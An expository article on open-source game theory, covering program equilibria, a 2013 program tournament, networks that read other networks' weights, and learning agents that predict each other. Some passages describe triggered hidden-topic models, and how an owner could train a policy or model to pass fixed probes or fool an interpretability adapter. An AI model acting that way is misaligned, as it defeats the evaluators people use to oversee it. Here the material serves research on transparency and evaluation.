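# Neural network weights and natural-language policies as the shared code in open-source games

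## What program games assume about shared code

Open-source game theory is the study of games between players who can read each other's decision procedures before anyone acts. In ordinary game theory, each player chooses an action, or a plan for choosing actions, and the other players have to guess it. In an open-source game, each player submits a procedure, typically a computer program, that takes the other players' procedures as input. Cooperation can then be stable in games where the usual analysis predicts that everyone defects.

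The idea of open-source games goes back to work on Turing machines in the 1980s, and most of its results concern short programs, whose text determines what they will do. The behaviour of current AI systems depends mostly on weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes, and sometimes also on a plain-language document that the model is instructed to follow. Either could replace the program in an open-source game. Whether the earlier results would still hold depends on their assumptions about the code.

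### The game and its equilibrium

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with no later round in which to reward or punish the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The literature labels these payoffs with letters: T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S rather than by exact values. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

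A program game adds a stage before this one. Each player submits a program, a computer runs each program with the text of the other as input, and the outputs are the actions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses π for the function that a program computes and ⌜π⌝ for the string of symbols that encodes it, so player 1 acts by computing π₁(⌜π₂⌝). The input is the other program's text, but the player would like to know how that program behaves. More generally, a submission is whatever a player shares, which need not be a program, and a reader is whatever interprets it.

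Tennenholtz named the solution concept in *Program equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a set of submissions such that no player gains by replacing only its own. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this as a Nash equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing which program to play.

The simplest program that exploits the new stage compares texts:

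```
CopyCheck(opponent):
    if text of opponent == my own text:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Suppose both players submit the copy-check program. The texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3. If one player switches to any other text, the comparison fails and the other player's copy-check program defects. The deviator then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. The program needs its own text to make the comparison, and it can get it through quining, a standard technique that lets a program reproduce its own source.

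Several people found this independently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Howard and McAfee with the construction and Tennenholtz with recognising it as an equilibrium of the larger game. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds Rubinstein to the list. Even when programs share code, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects.

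Programs that compare their text can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), any feasible payoffs can be achieved in some program equilibrium if each player gets more than its minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that value is 1.

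The weakness is that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy behaves. Barasz and colleagues describe a population of such programs as something close to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could carry a list of approved texts instead of only its own, but then someone has to decide before the game starts which programs deserve cooperation.

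### Running the other program, or proving something about it

A more natural approach is to find out what the opponent would do and do the same. The simplest program that does this passes its own source code to the opponent's program, runs that program, and copies the action it returns. This works against a program that always defects, but it fails against another program of the same design, because each keeps running the other and neither ever returns an action.

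Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired the regress with a small element of chance. The result, εGroundedFairBot, takes two lines:

```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent(EpsilonGroundedFairBot) and copy its action
```

When two copies meet, each level of the nested simulation stops with probability ε. The chance that the simulation continues beyond k levels is (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows, and the average depth is 1/ε, or 20 levels at ε = 0.05. The level that stops cooperates, and every level above copies that action, so both players cooperate with certainty. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In this program, the simulation takes the place of the previous round.

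Is it an equilibrium? A player who switches to a program that always defects will catch εGroundedFairBot cooperating with probability ε, and so earns 1 + 4ε on average. That is 1.2 at ε = 0.05, against 3 for staying put. A subtler deviator might cooperate only some of the time. Say it cooperates with probability q. The partner then cooperates with probability x = ε + (1 − ε)q, provided that the simulated run and the real one draw their random numbers separately, and the deviator's expected payoff comes to

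1 + 4x − q − qx.

For any ε up to one third, this rises with q, reaching 3 at q = 1. So with these payoffs, a player does not gain from partial defection either.

The method does not depend on how a program is worded, since a program with an extra comment returns the same action when run. Its drawback is the computing time it takes, and the online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticizes this program for that. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for a broader family of simulating programs when the players share a source of randomness, but showed that without one, such programs cannot attain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers.

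The remaining approach replaces the run with a proof. Barasz and colleagues call their basic program FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) cooperates:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which can also express facts about programs. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as those axioms prove only true statements. The outcome between two FairBots is less obvious, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

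By Löb's theorem, if a formal system of this kind can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can prove φ itself. When φ is "both FairBots cooperate", the conditional follows directly from the definition of FairBot, so a proof of φ exists, and both programs cooperate because of that proof.

FairBot does not simulate its opponent, and the two programs need not have any code in common. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and that even the formal systems in which they search for proofs can differ within limits. A version that could run would check all proofs up to some length N. The result still holds if N is large enough, though they concede that such programs are often very inefficient. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could safely have defected and gotten 5. Their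 improved program, PrudentBot, avoids this because it also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

This works because FairBot and its relatives have a form that suits the proof method. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. FairBot handles this by defecting whenever it finds no proof, so it will defect against some opponents who would have cooperated. A player may still be able to prove how a particular opponent will act, but cannot count on doing so when strangers can submit any program.

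### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 members of LessWrong, an online forum, tried the game with arbitrary programs. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that took only its opponent's source code as input and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Every entry played every other entry once, and the tournament prize was half a bitcoin. If an entry failed to answer in time, it scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the entry had defected.

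Participants submitted twenty-one programs, most under pseudonyms. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, which contains the host's announcement and the participants' comments, lists Margaret Sy first with 39 points, rpglover64 second with 38 and an entrant called THE BLACK KNIGHT third with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, with the winner's biased towards defection.

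In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, a paper about strategies written in prose, Glass (2026) takes this as evidence that attempts at analysis had failed thoroughly. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because a few points either way meant little. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26. One participant then ran the whole tournament another hundred times and averaged the scores. Quinn's program came first with 37.08 and selbram's second with 36.15. Sy's dropped to third with 34.95, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

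The top two programs in that more reliable ranking did take account of the opponent's code, though hardly as the theory intends. Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. The wait was meant to make any program that ran Quinn's code more than once exceed its own ten-second limit and lose a point. The program by selbram simulated its opponent and also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own source properly. It never cooperated in the original run. selbram had expected many more imitators in the field, and more mutual cooperation with them.

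Many entries simulated their opponents, and four of the longer ones used parallel threads so they could stop a simulation in time. One of those four, by nshepperd, crashed whenever it simulated a program that tried to run its own simulation. The program that finished last in both rankings searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread". According to one participant, it would have cooperated with a program that always defects, because that program's text contains none of those words.

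Time was a bigger obstacle here than Rice's theorem. Because entries were limited to ten seconds, anyone could determine an entry's behaviour by running it, but a program reading its opponent had only the same ten seconds. Randomness was a further obstacle. Almost a fifth of the entries made random choices, and such a program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match. Several participants thought that random entries would do badly in a second tournament because they are easy to detect and safe to defect on. That seems right, and it is a reason not to read too much into one pool of hobbyists' programs. Still, most of the programs that read their opponents' complete source code got little out of it. According to Glass, a successor tournament responded by building safe simulation of the opponent into the language.

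### Legibility, fidelity and well-foundedness

The claim that players "share their code" rests on several assumptions. These are easy to miss when the programs are short, because short programs often satisfy all of them.

*Legibility* is the degree to which a reader can predict from a submission how its owner will act. The copy-check program needs hardly any, because it recognises one text and treats all others as hostile. εGroundedFairBot needs an opponent that it can run and whose behaviour is consistent across runs, at least on average. FairBot needs an opponent whose behaviour it can feasibly prove things about. Legibility therefore depends on both the submission and the reader, and the same program may be legible to one reader but not to another. Glass defines the term in this relative way, and observes that legibility becomes a matter of degree when the reader is a language model, which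 can recognise a paraphrase but sometimes misreads.

*Fidelity* is the degree to which the submission determines the owner's action. In program games, the setup guarantees it. Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computing device, which executes the same file that the other player reads, and the host of the 2013 tournament ran the files that entrants had emailed to him. Without such an arrangement, a player could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. The other player could then predict the published program's output perfectly and still not know what its owner would do.

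Fidelity can also fail partially. A program that checks the clock acts on something besides its own text and its opponent's. Quinn added a timing condition as a long-shot attempt to detect whether another program was simulating his. Had it worked, his program would have behaved one way in simulation and another in the match, even though both ran the published file.

*Well-foundedness* is the property that mutual conditions ("I cooperate if you would") resolve to a definite action after finitely many steps. Text comparison has this property because it ends with the last character. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes the programs in Tennenholtz's original model as "loop-free", so they always halt. Programs that simulate each other need the ε to be well-founded, and programs that prove things about each other need Löb's theorem.

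One problem is that the regress may never stop. Another is that "I cooperate if and only if you do" is consistent with both players cooperating and with both defecting, so a designer who specifies only this condition leaves the outcome open. In εGroundedFairBot, the rule for the base case determines the outcome. If the program defected with probability ε where it now cooperates, two copies would always defect. Two copies of FairBot cooperate because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and defects otherwise.

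Each of these properties can fail while the other two hold. Two crude simulators, each a single line of code, are easy to read and do run on the shared device, but they never return an action. An encrypted or deliberately obfuscated program may halt promptly and fully determine its owner's behaviour, but a reader can learn nothing from it.

Weights look like the tangled program. Lin and colleagues call them opaque, and regard feeding one network's weights into another as computationally prohibitive and semantically ill-defined, partly because many different lists of numbers represent the same behaviour. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the file but none of the network's outputs. A copy-check on weights would be at least as brittle as one on source code. But one pass through an ordinary network takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always produces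 an answer. Anyone can read a plain-language document, but it does nothing until a person or a model interprets it, and the interpreter may depart from it. The table gives these first impressions, some of which do not hold up under closer examination.

| Submission | Legibility | Fidelity | Well-foundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | High for simple programs; no general method for arbitrary ones | Complete, if a shared device runs the file that the others read | Depends on the design: immediate for text comparison, needs a base case for simulation |
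| Set of weights | Low: the numbers do not show the behaviour | High, if these are the weights in use and nothing else steers the output | An output always arrives, but it need not respect any mutual condition |
| Written document | High for people and language models, with some misreading | Doubtful: the action comes from whoever interprets the text | Open: "I share if you would" allows two answers, and the interpreter picks one |

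## One neural network reading another's weights

Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit neural networks instead of programs. The architecture, meaning the number of layers and units and how they connect, is public and the same for both, so each player submits only a vector of weights, θ₁ or θ₂. A shared device loads θ₁ into the architecture, feeds in θ₂ as the input and takes player 1's action from the output. It then does the same with the roles reversed. If f is the function that the architecture computes, player 1 plays f(θ₁; θ₂) and player 2 plays f(θ₂; θ₁). The device guarantees fidelity, and computing each action takes one pass through a network, so the game always ends. Legibility remains an open question, because a network may not be able to get anything useful out of another network's weights.

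Lin and colleagues doubt that one neural network can learn to read another's weights. They work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several networks learn by trial and error in a shared environment and each has to guess how the others currently behave. Reading the other networks' weights would make the guessing unnecessary, but they describe two obstacles to this as insurmountable. The first, the "curse of dimensionality", is that a modern network can have billions of weights, and a network that grows to read its opponent gives the opponent more to read. The second, the "curse of representation", is that many weight vectors produce the same behaviour, so a reader would have to learn which differences matter. They see "currently no viable solution" to this second problem. Their case for sharing source code instead of weights rests on these two obstacles, but both are narrower than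 they suggest.

### Size

The calculation is easiest for the simplest kind of network, in which a separate weight connects each input to each unit of the first hidden layer. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) uses such networks in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though they receive only a score for how similar the two players are, not each other's weights. Each network has 11 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units, and 3 outputs. The paper gives a total of 8,964 parameters, including one for each input, or 8,953 without those 11.

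To read a copy of itself, such a network would need 8,953 more inputs. Each new input adds 100 weights, so the network grows to 904,253 parameters, too many for its enlarged input layer to read. Adding inputs for all of those raises the count to about 90 million. With n inputs, this design has 100n + 7,853 parameters, so it always has more parameters than inputs.

If each network has more weights than inputs, two networks cannot both take in all of each other's weights, even if they differ in size. For A to take in all of B's weights, A must have more weights than B. For B to take in all of A's, B must have more weights than A, and both cannot be true. A large network can read a small one in full, but not the reverse.

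*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* presents a more cautious version of this argument, which concerns what current methods do well and allows for exceptions. Full transparency requires at least one of the two models to take in a model with at least as many parameters as itself, whereas most successes of machine learning involve models far larger than their inputs. According to the paper, no known project had succeeded in training general-purpose networks under full transparency.

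A single unit without a bias is a tiny exception even among plain networks, because it has exactly as many weights as inputs. Suppose it cooperates when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and defects otherwise. Its inputs are the other player's weights, so both players compute the same number, θ₁·θ₂, and always take the same action. If both submit (1, 1), the sum is 2 and both cooperate. A player can change this outcome only by making the sum zero or negative, in which case both defect and it earns 1 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because neither player can defect while the other cooperates. If both submit (0, 0), mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since neither player alone can change the sum from zero.

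A more useful exception is a network that applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. A recurrent network takes in one number at a time and updates a running state. With a state of 50 numbers, it needs 2,500 weights to carry the state forward, 50 weights to bring in the next input, 50 biases, and 51 parameters for the output, or 2,651 in all. It can read a sequence of any length with these same parameters, so it can read all 2,651 parameters of a copy of itself. This takes 2,651 steps and about 6.8 million multiplications. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also reuse their weights from one position to the next.

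So the loop in which each network must outgrow the other affects only designs with separate weights for every input. For a recurrent reader of this kind, computation grows with the square of the network's size, reaching roughly 10¹⁸ multiplications for a billion weights. That is a lot but feasible for a single reading, and training the reader would take a great many readings. A state of 50 numbers also cannot hold everything in 2,651 weights, so the reader has to learn what to keep. "Computationally prohibitive" fairly describes doing this with today's largest models, but not the game in general.

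### Many weight vectors, one behaviour

A network with six parameters is enough to show the other obstacle. It has one input x and two hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight, adds a bias and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The output is

3·max(0, 2x − 1) − 2·max(0, −x + 3),

and the network cooperates when this is positive. The table lists the network alongside three altered versions. The last column gives the straight-line distance between the six parameters of each version and those of the original.

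| Version | Unit 1 (weight in, bias, weight out) | Unit 2 (weight in, bias, weight out) | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 3, −2 | −6 | 7 | 0 |
| Units swapped | −1, 3, −2 | 2, −1, 3 | −6 | 7 | 10 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 20, −10, 0.3 | −1, 3, −2 | −6 | 7 | 20.3 |
| One sign changed | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 3, 2 | 6 | 11 | 4 |

Swapping the units changes only the order in which the network adds two numbers. Rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weight and bias by 10, which makes its value 10 times larger, and divides its outgoing weight by 10, which cancels the increase. Both versions give the same output as the original for every x. The version with one changed sign has weights much closer to the original's, but it cooperates at x = 0, where the original defects. Distance between weight vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether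 two networks will act alike.

A network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units has 100!·50!·50!, or about 10²⁸⁷, equivalent orderings of its units. With ReLU units, each ordering also allows a continuous range of scales. A copy-check program that compares weights would defect against nearly all of these equivalent networks.

With a little extra computation, a copy-check can accept exact equivalents of this kind. It first rescales every hidden unit so that the unit's incoming weights and bias form a vector of length 1, adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate, and sorts the units in each layer by their first incoming weight. It then compares the sorted lists, which are the same for swapped and rescaled copies, apart from ties and rounding errors.

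It would still reject a network trained separately to behave the same way, because the two sets of weights would not match in any order. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that factoring out the symmetries between networks often becomes a matching problem with no known fast solution. It adds that transformers couple their parameters in ways that break the simple symmetries, and that researchers have only partly worked out which remain. To that extent, Lin and colleagues are right about representation.

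### A program around the weights

So far, only networks have read other networks' weights. But a network also needs a program, here called the wrapper, to load its weights, prepare its input and act on its output. Which equilibria exist depends on whether players may write their own wrappers. This follows directly from the definitions of the two games.

If players may write wrappers, a submission is a program that contains a long list of numbers, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem still applies. Like the copy-check program, a wrapper can hash both weight files and cooperate only if the hashes match. A hash is a short string that in practice differs whenever the files differ. A wrapper can also run the opponent's submission on its own and copy the opponent's action, as εGroundedFairBot does. This takes a single pass if the opponent submitted bare weights, but two such wrappers still need the ε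 to avoid simulating each other forever.

Running a network also avoids the curse of representation. Equivalent versions of a network produce the same output, so the wrapper doesn't need to detect that they are equivalent or interpret any individual weight.

Without wrappers, the networks have to detect any change that could make the opponent defect. Suppose the opponent's weights do not all fit in a network's input, so the architecture passes on only those of the first layer. A player can then leave its first layer alone and lower the bias of its output unit until its network always defects. The opponent's network receives the same input as before and still cooperates. The deviator therefore earns 5, so mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium in that game.

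Feeding in a hash of the opponent's weights would solve the problem of size, because a hash is short and still changes whenever the weights do. But to recognise a copy, the network would have to store its own hash in its weights, and storing it changes the hash. A program avoids this by quining, whereas a network would need weights that already contain their own hash, and a good cryptographic hash function makes those infeasible to find.

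The designer of the game can remove the difficulty by building the comparison into the architecture as an extra input s, which the device sets to 1 if the two weight files are identical and 0 if they differ. A network with two parameters can then cooperate when 2s − 1 is positive. If both players submit (2, −1), both cooperate. If one of them changes anything, s drops to 0, the other defects, and the deviator earns at most 1. This equilibrium is brittle, as copy-checking always is, because the pair (4, −2) produces the same behaviour but still triggers defection.

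Lin and colleagues are therefore right to doubt the game in which one network must interpret another's raw weights. Their argument does not rule out submitting weights, because a few lines of ordinary code around them restore the known equilibria.

### What networks have learned to read

Whether a network can learn to make sense of raw weights is also an empirical question, which researchers have studied since at least 2020 under the name weight-space learning. According to Han and colleagues, the early networks built for this predicted a classifier's accuracy and training settings from its weights or from statistics about them. These networks did not account for the symmetries in the weights and often failed on architectures they had not been trained on.

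Later networks that read weights have the symmetries built in. For the six-parameter network, such a reader can apply the same small function g to each hidden unit's three numbers and add the results. The sum g(2, −1, 3) + g(−1, 3, −2) is the same in either order, so swapping the units doesn't change it. To handle rescaling as well, g can take as inputs the outgoing weight times the incoming weight, the outgoing weight times the bias, and the sign of the outgoing weight. For unit 1, these are 6, −3 and "plus" both before and after the rescaling.

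Deeper networks are harder to read because reordering the hidden units in one layer rearranges the weights on both sides of it. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou et al., 2023) handles this by making the reader share parameters across all the positions that a reordering could exchange. This makes the reader permutation-equivariant, which means that reordering the hidden units of the network it reads reorders its intermediate results in the same way. A final sum or average can then make the output independent of the order. Parameter sharing also weakens the objection about size, because the reader does not need a separate weight for every input.

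Zhou and colleagues tested their readers on the weights of simple feedforward and convolutional networks. The readers predicted how well a classifier would do on new data, and chose which connections to keep in an untrained network. They also classified and edited implicit neural representations, which are small networks that each store one piece of data. A network that stores an image, for example, maps positions to colours. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) added attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate parts of their input, and improved accuracy at classifying implicit neural representations by up to 17% over existing methods. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) presents an algorithm that builds an equivariant reader for any collection of weights, given a description of its symmetries.

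So Lin and colleagues were mistaken to write in December 2025 that no viable solution existed, since there were several for small networks. Their claim is more accurate for large networks. Han and colleagues list scale and the variety of modern architectures as barriers, and consider the problem of building a reader that respects the symmetries across many architectures "largely unsolved". Most methods also need a large collection of trained networks to learn from.

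The larger problem is that these readers don't predict what a player would want to know. *WeightCLIP* (2026) describes how the field moved from predicting properties such as accuracy to building general representations of weights and generating new weights. Accuracy is an average over many inputs, but a player in a one-shot game cares about the opponent's action on one input, the player's own submission. A network that cooperates with everyone except that player has almost the same average cooperation rate as one that cooperates with everyone.

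The networks in these tasks also had no owner who gained by misleading the reader. Lin and colleagues' case for sharing raw policies has the same limit. It covers fully cooperative tasks, where nobody has a reason to deceive, and zero-sum games that a system plays against itself, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is neither fully cooperative nor zero-sum.

### Asking the network questions

A network can also ignore another network's weights and look at how it responds to a few well-chosen inputs. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Policy Evaluation Networks* to predict the return, or total reward, of a reinforcement learning policy. The policy is a network that maps the state of an environment to an action. They saw two drawbacks in giving the evaluator a flat list of the policy's weights: the evaluator's first layer would need at least as many weights as the policy,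 and the list would lose the dependencies between layers.

Their evaluator instead feeds the policy a set of artificial "probing states" and predicts the return from the resulting actions. The probing states start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the evaluator's weights, so that the policy's actions in those states become most informative about the return. This adjustment requires tracing how the policy's output depends on its input, which takes white-box access, meaning access to a network's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. Once the probing states are fixed, the evaluator needs only the policy's outputs.

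For a linear policy, observing its outputs on probe inputs is equivalent to reading its weights. The policy's output on a probe s is θ·s, and a hidden unit in a network that reads θ directly would compute the same number if the unit's own weights equaled s. The two approaches are no longer equivalent when the policy has hidden layers. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) points out that even a single hidden layer gives a policy many equivalent weight settings, which make the weights harder for another network to read but don't affect the policy's outputs.

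Harb and colleagues first sampled 40 random policies in an environment with two states and two actions, trained an evaluator on some of them, and found that it could predict the returns of the rest. They then experimented with balancing a pole on a cart and with a simulated swimming robot.

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, scaled the method up to policies with two hidden layers of 256 units, with 65,536 weights between those layers alone. They used 200 probes for simulated robots, but the actions to take in just three learned states were enough to clone a near-optimal policy for a swimming robot, and five states were enough for a hopping one. An evaluator trained on deep policies also guided the learning of linear policies that were competitive with the best policy in its training data.

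They also tried the method on classifiers of handwritten digits. A network that improved only by following the evaluator's predictions reached 82.5% accuracy with 10 probes and 87% with 50. In another test, the evaluator learned from random networks, none of which was more than 12% accurate on the training images. A new network that followed its predictions still reached about 65%.

These results are encouraging for legibility, since a network's outputs on a few probes can stand in for tens of thousands of weights. In the one-shot game, a player doesn't have to search for the right probe, because the only input that matters is the player's own submission, and a wrapper can run the opponent on it. Learned probes would be more useful in longer games, where a policy meets too many states to test them all.

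Faccio and colleagues compare the evaluator to a teacher who learns which questions to ask students and how to score the answers. The weakness of this method is that every policy gets the same questions, so an owner who knew them could train a policy to answer them well and behave differently on other inputs.

The experiments include no such owner, but both groups improve a policy much as one would, by changing its weights in the direction that raises the evaluator's prediction. Harb and colleagues warn that this can produce policies unlike any the evaluator has learned from, and suggest limiting the number of steps and checking that real performance is still rising. An owner who wanted a high prediction would use the same procedure without checking real performance.

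### Weight changes described in words

Researchers have tried to get plain-English descriptions of language models' weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start with a model the reader already has and ask what further training changed. They call the difference between the old and new weights a "weight diff". In their first experiment, each diff made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret trigger containing a three-digit code.

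Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these diffs, each with its own topic. Each diff was a low-rank adapter, a compact addition to a model's weight matrices that takes little compute to train. They then trained one further adapter on 4,660 of the diffs to make any altered model correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the remaining 100.

Another language model graded the answers for similarity to the true topic on a five-point scale. With Qwen3-4B, a model of about four billion parameters, the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the altered model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as a questioner who knew the secret trigger. It also kept most of its score when the trigger was an invisible character absent from the adapter's training. A second experiment used models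 trained on news stories that shared a headline. An adapter trained for that task recovered the headline with an average score of 4.22.

This is much closer to what a player would want than a prediction of accuracy, because the adapter reveals behaviour that doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. But the adapters don't generalise far. The one trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, both close to the result of just asking the model. So a player would have to know in advance what kind of secret to look for.

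Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to name the trigger instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models, which is no better than guessing. They suspect the task is harder in principle, and compare it to a function that returns "yes" only when the hash of its input equals a stored value. The code shows that the function can return "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is much harder. In an open-source game, this would be like learning that an opponent sometimes defects without learning against whom. A player in the one-shot game can still run the opponent on its own submission, but in a longer game it might not find out until the trigger came up.

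Goel and colleagues adapted their method from one by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), which trains a model to answer questions about activations, the intermediate values a network computes for a particular input. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter interprets the changed weights or the activations those weights produce. They also cite a warning by Li and colleagues (2025) that many tests of activation descriptions may not show that the describer has learned anything from inside the model.

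The researchers planted all the secrets in these experiments. The triggers hid the topics from ordinary questioning, but nobody tried to hide the topics from the adapter. An owner who tried would have an advantage, because the adapter works only when attached to the model it describes, so the answer comes from a network whose weights the owner has largely chosen. With a copy of the adapter, the owner could keep training the model until the description sounded harmless.

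## Learning agents that can predict each other: Hutter's experiments

A programmer can write εGroundedFairBot in two lines, but a learning agent would have to find such a policy by adjusting its parameters to increase its payoff, and it might well learn to defect instead. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) tested what happens when two learners can predict each other exactly. The paper first appeared in 2020, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes it as the only published work its authors knew of on machine learning in program equilibrium.

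### A policy made of four probabilities

In a two-action game, each of Hutter's players has a policy of four probabilities. The last column gives these probabilities for εGroundedFairBot.

| Symbol | Probability of | εGroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|
| s | predicting the opponent instead of acting independently | 0.999 |
| u | cooperating when acting independently | 1 |
| c | cooperating after predicting that the opponent cooperates | 1 |
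| d | cooperating after predicting that the opponent defects | 0 |

As with εGroundedFairBot, each prediction may require another, so Hutter caps s at 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001, to ensure the chain ends.

Let x_A and x_B be the probabilities that players A and B cooperate. Then

x_A = a_A + b_A·x_B, where a = (1 − s)u + sd and b = s(c − d).

Here a is the probability that a player cooperates if it can only ever predict defection, and b measures how strongly its cooperation depends on the opponent's. Player B has the same equation with the roles reversed. Solving the two together gives

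x_A = (a_A + b_A·a_B) / (1 − b_A·b_B).

The cap on s keeps the denominator above zero, so there is always exactly one answer. Hutter's formula covers any number of actions. It replaces u with a list v of probabilities, one for each action, and replaces c and d with a table M of responses to each predicted action. With I as the identity matrix, player A's action probabilities are

w_A = (I − s_A·s_B·M_A·M_B)⁻¹ [(1 − s_A)v_A + s_A(1 − s_B)M_A·v_B].

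For two εGroundedFairBots, a = 0.001 and b = 0.999. The two-action formula gives 0.001999/0.001999, so both cooperate with probability 1. Against an unconditional defector, which has a = b = 0, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.001.

### Three ways to learn

Hutter's players repeatedly play a one-shot game and update their parameters after each round. A *naive* learner changes its parameters in the direction that most increases its own expected payoff, treating the opponent's parameters as fixed even though the opponent is also learning.

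LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, takes the opponent's learning into account. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. If V_A and V_B are the expected payoffs and θ_A and θ_B the parameters, player A adjusts θ_A to increase

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇V_B),

where ∇V_B is the direction in which player B would change θ_B to increase its own payoff, and η is the size of the step that A assumes B will take. Since ∇V_B depends on θ_A, A can also change its own parameters to influence what B learns next. This is called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues tried it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they were surprised to see their agents rediscover tit for tat.

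Letcher and colleagues introduced Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), also in 2018. SOS multiplies the shaping part of LOLA's update by a factor between 0 and 1, recalculated at every step. The factor is as large as it can be without making the resulting update point against an update that only anticipates the opponent's step. It goes to zero wherever a naive learner would stop.

Hutter illustrates the difference with a bargaining game. A proposer splits $10 either evenly or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and a responder can reject the uneven split, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept it, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to reject it, because rejection gives the proposer a reason to offer an even split. An SOS responder behaves much like a naive one in this game.

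LOLA's assertiveness can hurt both players when both use it. In another of Hutter's examples, two LOLA learners do worse than two SOS learners, but a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner. Two owners choosing between the algorithms would therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Hutter's experiments thus involve transparency both during play, when the players predict each other's actions, and during learning, when LOLA and SOS learners also use each other's parameters and payoffs.

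### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hutter uses the payoffs T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0. With these numbers, player A's expected payoff simplifies to

10 − 10x_A + 30x_B.

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 10 and raises the other player's by 30. Since x_B = a_B + b_B·x_A, player A gains from cooperating more only if 30b_B is greater than 10, that is, if b_B is above one third. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) derives a threshold for a related model, and with these payoffs that threshold is also one third.

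This explains why naive learners defect. Hutter starts all four probabilities close to one half, so c and d are nearly equal and b is close to zero. Neither player's cooperation depends much on the other's, so both gain by cooperating less. Player A could give B a reason to cooperate by increasing b_A, but a naive learner has no incentive to do this. It treats B's parameters as fixed, in which case A's payoff depends only on how often A cooperates, not on whether its cooperation is conditional. LOLA does have an incentive, because it takes into account how b_A affects the direction in which B will learn.

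Hutter ran each setting 100 times, with 1,000 learning steps per run and an actual step size of 1. When two LOLA learners assumed a step size of η = 0.1, they behaved like naive learners and ended up defecting. Around η = 3, mutual cooperation was almost guaranteed. At much higher values, mutual cooperation became less common but was still the most likely outcome.

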